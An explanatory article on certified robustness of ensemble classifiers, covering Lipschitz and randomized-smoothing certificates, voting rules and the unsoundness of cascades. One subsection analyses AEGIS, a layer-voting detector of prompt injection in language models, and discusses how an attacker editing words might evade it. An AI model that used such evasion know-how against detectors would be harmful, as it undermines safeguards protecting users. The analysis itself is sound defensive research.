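# Certified robustness of ensemble classifiers: how combining members changes the provable radius

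## What is a certified radius, and how do ensembles combine their members?

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Certified robustness is an area of machine learning that studies classifiers whose labels come with a proof, or certificate, that the label cannot change if the input moves by less than a stated distance. An ensemble consists of several classifiers, called its members, and a fixed rule that combines their outputs into a single label.

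Engineers have long used ensembles to gain accuracy, but *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) points out that their effect on certified robustness is less well understood. The question is whether an ensemble has a larger certified radius than its members.

### Why surviving attacks is not a proof

The demand for proofs arose because an attacker can usually make a trained network mislabel an image it had classified correctly, with a change too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of these adversarial examples to two research groups working independently. The paper also notes that such changes take little computation to find, but random noise of the same size seldom changes the label, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem.

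Most early defences were empirical. The best known, adversarial training, runs an attack during training and trains the network to classify the altered inputs correctly. This makes networks harder to fool, but according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, we can say at most that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change. A better attack may still find one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, note that many defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 turned out to be inadequate soon after the acceptances came out.

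A certificate covers every input within the stated distance, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *LiST* (2026) explains that the share of inputs with a certificate is at most the share on which the classifier is truly robust, which is at most the share that survives attack. If certificates cover 50% of a test set and 70% survives the best known attack, the classifier is truly robust on somewhere between 50% and 70% of the set. We can't tell from these numbers whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

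A classifier can therefore be robust without being certifiable. Brau and colleagues also give the opposite case. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate guarantees little robustness.

### Radius, soundness and the usual measures

Two measures of how far an input moves are common. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. If three pixel values change by 0.3, 0.4 and 0, the L2 size of the change is 0.5 and its L-infinity size is 0.4. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel across its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

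The *robust radius* at an input is the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) sets it to zero wherever the classifier is wrong, which is convenient for scoring a test set. The definition used here does not depend on the correct label, so correctness enters only through the accuracy measures below.

For a neural network the robust radius is very hard to compute. Deciding exactly whether any label change exists within a given distance is an NP-complete problem for common network types, which means that no known method avoids a cost that can explode with the size of the network. Certification methods therefore settle for a *certified radius*, a proven lower bound:

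0 ≤ certified radius ≤ robust radius.

A certifier is *sound* if it never certifies a radius within which the label can change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier *vacuous* if it certifies no input at all. A vacuous certifier is still sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a certifier useful. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, meaning they sometimes return nothing, or a small radius, for a very stable input.

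A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change. If the certified radius is 0.3, the label might change at 0.31 or not until 3. So when an ensemble has a larger certified radius than its members, the ensemble may be more stable, or the proof may give a tighter bound for it.

Papers often report *certified accuracy* at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It cannot rise as r grows. In the early ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who chose the best setting for each radius, it was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Greater robustness came with lower standard accuracy, which was 67% with the setting for radius 0.5 and 44% with the setting for 3.0.

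The *average certified radius* (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test inputs, with errors and abstentions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. If a classifier gets two of four test inputs right, with certified radii of 0.9 and 0.3, gets one wrong and abstains on the last, its ACR is (0.9 + 0.3)/4 = 0.3 and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 25%. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, report their main gains for ensembles in ACR, though researchers dispute the measure because large gains on easy inputs can raise it.

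### The Lipschitz certificate

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The gap between the top score and the runner-up is the *score margin*. A large margin guarantees robustness only if there is also a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

The *Lipschitz constant* L supplies that limit. If every class score has constant L, then moving the input by a distance t changes each score by at most L·t. In the worst case the top score falls by L·t while the runner-up rises by L·t, so the margin shrinks by at most 2L·t. The label is safe as long as some margin remains, which gives

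certified radius = score margin / (2L).

The formula holds for any norm, provided that L and the radius are measured in the same norm. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, the margin is 1 and L is 1.5 with respect to the L-infinity norm, so the certified radius is 1/3. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the margin to 10 and L to 15, so the radius would not change.

Some papers print √2·L where this formula has 2L because their L measures something different. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the L2 movement of the whole list of scores. When the list moves by a length of 1, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2, not 2, because one score cannot fall by 1 while another rises by 1. Brau and colleagues show that the factor is 2 again for the L-infinity norm.

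Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, but finding a good L is hard. The quick way is to multiply the constants of the successive layers, but the product is usually far too large. In an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found their computed constant to be about 40 times their estimate of the true one, and an overestimate of that size shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Much of the work in this area therefore focuses on designing networks that have a small L by construction and training them to produce wide margins under that constraint.

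Even with a correct L, the formula can certify a smaller radius than the true one, because its factor of 2 assumes that the two leading scores move in opposite directions. Petrov and colleagues construct a classifier with one input coordinate in which both scores rise at nearly the same rate. At x = 2 the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, a margin of 0.2. The steepest slope of either score anywhere is 1.3, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08. But the difference between the scores changes at a rate of only 0.2, and dividing the margin by that rate gives a radius of 1. This radius is exact, since the label changes at x = 3. Bounding the difference between scores never gives a smaller radius than bounding each score separately.

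### The randomized smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for that network. To label an input, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve, independently for each coordinate) to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise level, sigma, is the standard deviation of the noise.

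Let p_A be the probability that the network returns the winning label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its label within an L2 radius of

(sigma/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function: it takes a probability and returns how many standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve correspond to it. Since the other labels together have probability 1 − p_A, p_B can be no larger than that, and substituting this worst value gives the form in general use:

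certified radius = sigma · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With sigma = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 0.84 and the radius is 0.42. Raising p_A to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16. Any change to the underlying classifier that raises p_A at the same noise level therefore increases the radius, which is one reason to use an ensemble as the underlying classifier.

The proof considers the worst-case classifier compatible with p_A. Shifting the input by a distance t shifts the cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that return label A on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose probability of returning A falls most has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. On the shifted cloud, it still returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/sigma), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This probability stays above one half as long as t is less than sigma · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In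 the numerical example, a shift of 0.42 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5. If only p_A and p_B are known about the network, no larger L2 radius is provable.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be far less stable. Since p_A must be estimated by sampling, in practice the certificate uses a lower estimate of p_A and holds only with high probability.

### What no certificate covers

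Both formulas guarantee that a label doesn't change within the certified radius, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate for its wrong label. In their extreme example, a useless classifier certifies every input because it always returns the same label with a constant probability of 0.75.

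The guarantee also covers only the chosen kind of change. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can alter many pixel values, so a small L2 or L-infinity radius is unlikely to cover it. For an input with n coordinates, an L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so an L2 radius of 1.0 protects against a uniform change of about 0.0026 per coordinate, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels. The guarantee does not cover other types of attack, such as a hidden trigger planted during training.

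Certified accuracy is also specific to the test set used, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on the few standard image collections transfer to the inputs a deployed system will receive. They argue that certificates may amount to "security theater" for users who overlook these conditions. This criticism concerns how people present and use certificates, and the mathematics of a sound certificate still holds. The same limits apply to an ensemble, however large its certified radius.

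### How the members' outputs become one answer

An ensemble is a classifier, so the definitions above apply to it. Its robust radius is the distance to the nearest input at which the *combined* label differs. That distance depends on the combination rule.

In a *hard vote*, each member casts one vote for the label it returns, and the label with the most votes wins. A *weighted vote* gives some members' votes more weight than others'. Both rules discard the members' scores, so a member that barely prefers its label counts as much as an equally weighted member that strongly prefers its own. The *vote margin* is the top label's votes minus the runner-up's.

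In *score averaging*, the ensemble averages the members' scores for each label, with or without weights, and returns the label with the highest average. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, mainly average confidences, which are scores that each member has scaled to be positive and add up to one. Horváth and colleagues average the raw scores, before this scaling. Using confidences limits each member's influence on the average, but raw scores have no upper limit, so one member with very large scores can outweigh all the others.

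Under the *max-margin* rule, which Yang and colleagues also analyse, the ensemble returns the label chosen by the member with the largest score margin at the given input. The deciding member may therefore change with the input.

These rules can disagree completely. Suppose three members assign the following confidences to labels A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Member's label | Score margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
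| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | A | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | A | 0.06 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 | B | 0.06 |

The hard vote returns A by two votes to one. Averaging returns B, which every member ranks second. The max-margin rule uses member 3's prediction and returns C. A weighted vote that gave member 3 three votes would also return C. Since the rules can return different labels, they may also have different radii, and a certificate proved for one rule does not necessarily hold for another.

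### Three lines in the plane

An ensemble of three linear classifiers illustrates the comparison. Each member labels points in the plane as A or B, with a straight line as the boundary between the two labels. The input to be certified is at the origin, on the A side of all three boundaries and at the same L2 distance d from each.

The direction from the input straight towards a member's boundary is that boundary's normal. The three normals point 120 degrees apart, so the three lines form an equilateral triangle with the input at its centre. Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the normals, each of length 1. Member i has the signed score

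sᵢ(x) = d − uᵢ·x,

where uᵢ·x is how far x has moved in the direction uᵢ. The member returns A where the score is positive and B where it is negative, and the size of the score is its margin. The scores are linear and unbounded: they go on rising or falling at the same rate however far the input travels.

Each member's robust radius is exactly d, and both single-network certificates give this value. For the Lipschitz certificate, we split the signed score sᵢ into sᵢ/2 for label A and −sᵢ/2 for label B. Each half has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and the margin at the origin is d, so the certified radius is d / (2 × 1/2) = d. For the smoothing certificate, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-label linear classifier leaves its boundary unchanged. The noisy input stays on the A side with probability Φ(d/sigma), which the formula converts back to d. Any radius the ensemble gains or loses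 therefore comes from the combination, not from slack in the members' certificates.

At the origin all three members return A, and so does the ensemble under every rule. How far must the input move before the ensemble returns B under a hard vote, equal-weight score averaging, or the max-margin rule? The simplest attempt at an answer uses only the members' labels and their three certified radii.

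## What can be guaranteed by counting the members' own certificates?

Suppose each member has a certifier that reports whether it can prove that the member's label stays the same within a chosen radius r of the input. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, give a rule that turns these reports into a sound certificate for a hard vote. The rule needs nothing else from the members, so a neural network and a decision tree can vote together, each with its own certification method, as long as all the certificates use the same norm.

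### The voting rule and its proof

Let A be the label that wins the vote at the input, counting every member whether or not it has a certificate. Three totals matter:

- C_A, the votes for A from members with a certificate at radius r
- C_j, the votes for another label j from members with a certificate at r
- U, the votes of all members without a certificate at r, whatever their label.

The rule certifies A at radius r if, for every other label j,

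C_A > U + C_j.

This holds because, if the input moves anywhere within distance r, the certified supporters of A still return A. Their certificates are sound, so A keeps at least C_A votes. Any rival j keeps its C_j certified votes. Its other votes can come only from uncertified members, since members certified for other labels cannot switch. In the worst case j gets all U uncertified votes, for a total of U + C_j. That is less than C_A, so A beats every rival and the ensemble returns A everywhere within distance r.

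The proof also works for a weighted vote, with sums of weights in place of counts, as long as the weights are the same at every input. If the weights changed with the input, a small perturbation could lower A's total even though every member certified for A still predicted A.

If three members have randomized smoothing certificates, each with a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.003. The ensemble's certificate holds whenever all three are correct.

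### The ensemble's radius is a median

As r grows, members lose their certificates one after another. Each supporter of A that loses its certificate takes a vote from the left side of the inequality and adds one to the right. Once the inequality fails, it therefore fails at every larger r, and the ensemble's certified radius is the largest r at which it holds. Take three equal members that all return A, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

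| Radius r | Certified votes for A | Uncertified votes | Does the rule certify A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 1 | 2 | no |
| above 0.9 | 0 | 3 | no |

The ensemble's certified radius is 0.5, the median of the three. It is also the median for any odd number of equally weighted, unanimous members, since the rule then requires a majority of them to have certificates at that radius. For an even number, it is the lower of the two middle values. With two members this is the smaller radius, so pairing a network with a second, equally weighted one can never raise the radius that the count certifies at an input where both agree.

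Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) use a weighted median for unequal weights in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. They sort the members from largest radius to smallest and add up the weights until the sum exceeds half of the total. The radius of the last member added is the ensemble's certified radius. If the members above had weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the certified radius would be 0.9, because the third member outweighs the other two. No choice of weights gives more than the largest radius among A's supporters, since A has no certified votes beyond it.

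One member's proof for a radius of 0.9 doesn't raise the ensemble's guarantee above 0.5, because the proof covers only that member's label and the other two members could still outvote it. Taking the largest radius is valid when the radii come from several certification methods applied to the *same* classifier, the case that *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) studies. Each method then gives a lower bound on the same robust radius, so the largest bound also holds.

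### When members disagree

A dissenting member does not always reduce the ensemble's certified radius. Suppose there are only two labels and the member with radius 0.2 returns B instead of A. The ensemble's radius stays at 0.5, because that vote was already counted as lost at any r above 0.2. If the member with radius 0.9 dissents instead, A needs both remaining votes, and the ensemble's radius falls to 0.2. In general, with two labels, the ensemble's radius is still the median of the members' radii, with each dissenter's radius set to zero.

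With more than two labels, the rule can certify a winner that has no absolute majority. Suppose that two of five equal members return A and the other three return B, C and D, all with certificates at radius r. A has two certified votes, each rival has one, and there are no uncertified votes. Since 2 > 0 + 1, the rule certifies A with only 40% of the votes. The other three members could outvote A if they agreed on a label, but their certificates guarantee that each keeps its own label within the radius.

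If the member that returns D loses its certificate, its vote might go to B, and the inequality fails because 2 is not greater than 1 + 1. The ensemble's radius can therefore depend on a dissenter's certificate. For example, if the two supporters of A have radii of 0.6 and 0.8, and the three dissenters have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the ensemble's certified radius is 0.3. An uncertified vote for A can be worse for A than a certified vote for a minor rival, because the uncertified vote might move to the strongest rival.

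### No assumption of independence

The counting rule doesn't need the members to make their mistakes independently or in different places, though arguments for voting often assume that they do. Its proof allows for an attacker who can flip every uncertified member to the same rival with the same small change, so the certificate remains sound even if the members are identical copies of one network.

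For the same reason, counting certificates does not give a larger certified radius at a given input when the members have different weaknesses. In the example of the three lines, every member has a certified radius of d. All three votes are certified up to d and none are beyond it, so the ensemble's certified radius is also d.

No sound rule that uses only the members' labels and radii at the origin can certify a radius larger than d here. If the three boundaries were the same line, a step just beyond d would flip all three members, so d would be the exact radius. The labels and radii would be the same as in the triangle, so the rule must give the same answer in both cases. To prove a larger radius, a certifier would have to check all the members against the same perturbation.

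### One input and a whole test set

At any single input, counting certificates never guarantees a larger radius than the best member's. Over a test set, the ensemble can still have higher certified accuracy than any member, because different members may have large certified radii at different inputs.

Mangal and colleagues illustrate this with three equal members and 100 inputs, numbered 0 to 99. Each member is correct and certified at the chosen radius on 50 of them: the first on inputs 0 to 49, the second on 25 to 74, and the third on 0 to 24 and 50 to 74. Exactly two members are therefore certified for the correct label on each of inputs 0 to 74. Two such votes are enough to certify the ensemble, so its certified accuracy is 75%.

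This is the most that three equal members at 50% can reach. On 100 inputs they have 150 correct, certified answers in total, and the ensemble needs at least two of these for each input it certifies correctly. One is not enough, because each of the other two votes is then either uncertified or certified for a rival, and either kind breaks the inequality. The ensemble can therefore be correct and certified on at most 150/2 = 75 inputs.

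The members' certified accuracies alone do not determine the result, as other arrangements of the same kind show:

| Where the three members are correct and certified | Each member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two members on each of 75 inputs | 50% | 75% |
| All three on the same 50 inputs | 50% | 50% |
| All three on 25 shared inputs, and each alone on 25 others | 50% | 25% |
| Each alone on its own third of the inputs | about 33% | 0% |

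In the last row, almost every input has a member with a correct, certified answer, but no input has two. Voting therefore needs members that succeed on different inputs but still overlap enough to form majorities. Even in the best arrangement, with two labels and an odd number N of equally weighted members, the ensemble's certified accuracy is at most 2N/(N + 1) times the members' average, which is less than double.

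### What happened with trained networks

Mangal and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They first used networks from other researchers, who had trained each new network only on the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. They then trained their own sets of three networks, each on all the training data, varying only the random elements of training. They compared the best single member with an equal vote and with a weighted vote whose weights they fitted to the training data. The table gives certified accuracy for some of their settings.

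| Training | Test set and radius | Best member | Equal vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | MNIST, L-infinity 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| In sequence | MNIST, L2 1.58 | 43.52% | 6.42% | 43.52% |
| In sequence | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 46.43% | 18.58% | 46.43% |
| In sequence | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 20.58% | 10.78% | 19.00% |
| Each on all data | MNIST, L-infinity 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
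| Each on all data | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| Each on all data | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

The equal vote had lower certified accuracy than the best member in all 23 settings, 15 with sequential training and eight without. Sequential training comes close to the case of disjoint thirds, because each network specialises in inputs where the others fail. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the six members almost never produced a certified majority.

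The weighted vote never beat the best member either, because in every setting one member received more than half of the total weight, usually over 99% in the sequential ensembles. Such a member decides both the label and the certificate alone, so the ensemble is equivalent to that one network. Sometimes that network was not the best member. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with 19.00% received more weight than another with 20.58%.

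The paper attributes the result for networks trained on all the data to too much overlap and almost no diversity. This explanation doesn't fit the harder settings well. In the last row of the table, at least one member certified the correct label on at least 52.33% of the images, based on the paper's separate results for a cascade, which uses the first member that certifies its answer. Two or more members did so on only 37.07%, so exactly one did on at least 15% of the images. These members did differ, but in a way that an equal vote can't use. The vote raised standard accuracy in the same setting from 54.39% to 57.40%, so a gain in standard accuracy from voting doesn't imply a gain in certified accuracy.

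Horváth and colleagues had more success with members trained specifically for such a vote. Each member is a set of decision stumps, simple rules that each compare one input coordinate with a threshold, rather than a neural network. They train 20 members in sequence, and after each one they raise the weight of the training inputs it could not certify correctly to exactly half of the total. If a member fails on 20% of the weight, for instance, each failed input counts two and a half times as much in the next round. The other half stays on inputs that the member certified correctly, so successive members are more likely to overlap in what they certify than networks trained only on the inputs left over from earlier ones.

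In distinguishing the digits 1 and 5, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.8 from 91.6%, for one set of stumps trained without reweighting, to 96.3% for the vote. On pictures of shoes, it rose from 81.2% to 84.5% at radius 0.4, but for the digits 2 and 6 it stayed at 89.6%. These results show that the counting rule can improve certified accuracy in practice. They don't show that large networks would gain as much, because the tasks have only two labels and the members are very simple.

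### A vote over the layers of one network

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of count inside a single language model. Its system, AEGIS, looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. AEGIS computes a score from the hidden state at each of several layers. In hard-voting mode, a layer votes to flag the text if its score reaches a threshold, and AEGIS flags the text if the number of votes reaches a quorum.

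Each layer's score is linear in its hidden state, so the exact distance to the layer's decision boundary is the threshold minus the score when the scoring direction has length 1. For a harmless text that no layer flags, the proposition in the paper gives the ensemble's radius as the q-th smallest of these distances, where q is the quorum. Any smaller perturbation can flip at most q − 1 layers, too few to flag the text. With three layers at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and a quorum of two, the radius is 0.5, the median again.

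The paper proves only that this radius is a lower bound, though it calls the radius exact. The proof adds the same perturbation to every layer's hidden state, and as with the three lines, a single perturbation might have to be larger than this radius to cross q differently oriented boundaries. The radius would be exact if an attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each layer, all within the same size limit.

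The proposition doesn't assume that the layers are independent. The paper's bound on the false alarm rate does, and the paper lists this assumption among its limitations. Suppose each of three layers wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts. If the errors are independent, at least two layers flag the same harmless text 2.8% of the time. If all three layers err on the same texts, the rate is 10%. The worst case is 15%, by the same arithmetic that gave 75% above.

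A further difficulty is that a perturbation of a given size may not be equally significant at every layer. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the L2 norm of hidden states often grows by several orders of magnitude between the input and the last layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured smaller increases, by a factor of 4.4 in one Qwen3 model and 1.5 in a Gemma model. A perturbation of length 5 is large for a hidden state of length 10 and negligible for one of length 300. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), perturbations of size 60 in one model and 2 in another had similar effects because they were equally large relative to the typical hidden state.

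This may matter little for the default setup of AEGIS, which uses three layers starting halfway through a Qwen3 model. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that norms in this model family stay fairly stable over the first three quarters of the layers and rise sharply after that. For layers further apart, one remedy is to divide each distance by the typical norm at its layer before sorting. Distances of 2, 5 and 9 at layers with norms of 10, 50 and 300 become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.03, so the layer that seemed hardest to flip is now the easiest. The counting proof still works, with a perturbation limit that scales with each layer's norm.

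Even after rescaling, the radius doesn't guarantee protection against real attacks. The proposition protects harmless texts from being flagged, but an attacker who hides instructions wants a harmful text to pass. The same count would cover that case if it used the distances of the layers that flag the text. However, the attacker can only edit words, and without a bound on how far an edit moves the hidden states, the radius can't be converted into a number of changed words. The proposition also doesn't apply to AEGIS's default mode, which adds up the layers' scores instead of counting votes.

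## Why is it unsafe to trust the first member that certifies its answer?

An equal vote gains nothing from an input that only one member can certify. A *cascade* is meant to make use of such inputs. It tries the members in a fixed order, returns the label of the first one that can certify its label at the chosen radius r, and reports that member's certificate as the ensemble's own. If this were sound, three members that each certify a different third of the inputs would together certify all of them, while an equal vote would certify none.

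In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues introduced the cascade because training a network for certificates restrains its weights so strongly that many become zero, which leaves part of the network unused. They trained their networks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. These are the sequential networks that did so badly in an equal vote. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, they reported certified accuracy of 63.6% for a cascade, against 53.9% for a single network. Standard accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%.

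If no member can certify its label, the original cascade returns "no certificate". Mangal and colleagues, who showed that cascades are unsound, use a version that returns the last member's label instead.

### Two members and two nearby inputs

The proof uses only two members and two inputs, x and x', that lie within r of each other. In a numerical version, the input has one coordinate and r = 1. Each member returns A below its boundary and B above it, with the boundary at −0.5 for member 1 and 1.2 for member 2. Both certifiers are perfect, so each certified radius is the exact distance from the input to that member's boundary.

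| | At x = 0 | At x' = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | B, distance 0.5, no certificate | B, distance 1.1, certified |
| Member 2 | A, distance 1.2, certified | A, distance 0.6, no certificate |
| Cascade | A, certified at radius 1 | B, certified at radius 1 |

The cascade certifies label A at input 0 with radius 1, yet it returns B at 0.6. Both versions of the cascade fail because a certified member supplies the label at each of these inputs. With the fallback, the label already changes at 0.5, where member 1 becomes certified, so the robust radius is half the claimed one.

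Both members' certificates are correct, and member 2 does return A everywhere within 1 of the origin. But its certificate can't be passed on to the cascade, because it covers only member 2's label, not whether the cascade selects member 2 to answer. In effect, a cascade is a weighted vote that gives all the weight to one member, and that member changes with the input. The proof of the sound voting rule requires fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to the cascade.

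Reversing the order doesn't help. Member 2 then answers first at 0, again with a certified A, but it loses its certificate at 0.6, so the cascade moves on to member 1 and returns B. A cascade can therefore fail because an earlier member gains a certificate or because the answering member loses one.

Using different members for different inputs can be safe. In randomized smoothing, Horváth and colleagues run the full ensemble only when the members of a fixed subset disagree. Their certificate covers this whole procedure, including the choice of members.

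### What an attack found

Mangal and colleagues turned their proof into an attack and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had published. For each test image, the attack lists the members whose label differs from the cascade's answer. It then searches within the radius for an altered image on which one of these members certifies its answer and no earlier member does. It always tries the last member too, because the fallback rule lets that member answer without a certificate.

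Running the certifiers at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the members' scores as a guide. It raises the target member's score for its label relative to the other labels and brings the earlier members' top scores as close together as possible. The table shows results for some of the small networks. "Surviving accuracy" is the share of all test images that the cascade labels correctly and for which the attack found no label change.

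| Test set and radius | Best member, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Share of claimed images with a counterexample | Cascade, surviving accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 11.51% | 50.13% |
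| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 46.05% | 49.89% | 3.61% | 49.27% |

The attack found counterexamples in all 15 settings, so every claimed figure is too high. It broke 41% to 89% of the claimed certificates on MNIST and 3% to 18% on CIFAR-10.

A cascade's surviving accuracy is lower than the certified accuracy of its best member in seven of the paper's 15 settings, all on MNIST, and in one of those the difference is only 0.06 percentage points. It is higher in the remaining MNIST setting and in all seven CIFAR-10 settings. These results don't support the paper's further conclusion that surviving accuracy is "almost always lower".

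If a cascade's surviving accuracy under attack is lower than its best member's certified accuracy, the cascade is certainly less robust than that member, since the member's certificates are sound. A higher surviving accuracy doesn't settle the comparison, because a stronger attack might break more images. On one MNIST cascade at radius 0.3, a slower version of the attack that ran the actual certifiers reduced surviving accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

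The results may overstate the failures of the original cascade. Some of the counterexamples may rely on the fallback to an uncertified last member, where the original would have returned "no certificate" instead of a wrong label. The paper doesn't report these cases separately. It also didn't test the cascade behind the 63.6% figure, because the published files contain only one of its members. That figure has no valid proof, though these experiments didn't refute it. The 53.9% figure for the single network is still valid.

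Sequential training probably makes the problem worse. If the first network certifies about 95% of the training digits, the later ones train only on the remaining 5%, which does little to teach them to label the other digits correctly. An equal vote of the six members trained for MNIST at radius 0.1 has a standard accuracy of only 61.68%, compared with 98.96% for the best member. The members therefore often disagree even on unaltered images, so the attack has more members to target.

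### A condition that makes the certificate valid

If a member has a certificate for radius r at x', it must return the same label at x, because x lies within r of x'. In the example, member 1's certificate at 0.6 implies that it also returns B at 0. Comparing the members' labels at 0 would have revealed the danger before anyone altered the input.

This leads to a sound certificate for a single input. A lemma in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) contains both steps of the proof of the condition below, but the condition itself does not come from a published paper.

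Take a cascade built for radius r. It returns A everywhere within r of x if some member k meets two requirements:

- member k has a certificate at x for radius 2r
- member k and every member before it return A at x.

The proof also assumes that member k's certified radius shrinks by no more than the distance the input moves. Let x' be any input within r of x. Member k's certified radius at x' is at least 2r − r = r, so it still certifies A, and the cascade stops at member k or earlier. If it stops at an earlier member, that member's certificate at x' covers x. The member returns A at x, so it also returns A at x'. The cascade returns A in either case. It never reaches the members after k, so they may disagree.

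The exact robust radius satisfies the assumption that moving the input by t shrinks the radius by at most t. The Lipschitz certificate also satisfies it when a single constant L applies to all inputs, since the move reduces the margin by at most 2L·t and so the radius by at most t. The randomized smoothing radius satisfies it if p_A is exact, but a sampled estimate may happen to be lower at x', and the member may then lose its certificate. The certifier that Wong and colleagues use would need a separate proof, because it replaces parts of the network with linear approximations whose slopes depend on the input and the radius, so a smaller region inside the original one doesn't guarantee a tighter bound.

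The repaired cascade can certify a larger or smaller radius than an equal vote. Suppose three members all return A, with certified radii of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The vote certifies only the median, 0.1, but a cascade built for any r up to 0.45 meets the condition through its third member. If all three radii are 0.5, the vote certifies 0.5 and the cascade only 0.25. At any single input, the cascade can certify at most half the best member's radius under this condition, so any advantage over the best member must come from certifying more inputs across a test set.

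Wong and colleagues' tables don't include certificates at twice the radius for the same networks, so we don't know how much of their claimed gain would remain after doubling the radius. Doubling is unnecessary if "no certificate" is an acceptable outcome, for instance because a person then checks the image. When all members return A at x, any certified answer within r of x must also be A, so the original cascade can return only A or "no certificate" there.

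### Why the theory of cascades survives

Mangal and colleagues list the work of Blum and colleagues among the unsound cascades. But the counterexample doesn't contradict Blum and colleagues' main theorem, which bounds the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error rather than certifying individual inputs.

The theorem concerns members that are each robust on only a small share of inputs. In each round, a training method produces a network from inputs on which no earlier network is robust at radius 2r. The new network must be robust at 2r on at least a share β of these inputs and mislabel at most a share e of them without any attack. After T rounds, the cascade's error rate under attacks of size r is at most

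e/β + (1 − β)^T.

The first term accounts for members that answer with a wrong label, and the second accounts for inputs on which no member is robust at 2r. Suppose β is 10% and the goal is 90% accuracy under attack. Thirty networks with e = 0.5% are enough, since 0.005/0.1 + 0.9³⁰ is about 9.2%, which is below the 10% error allowed.

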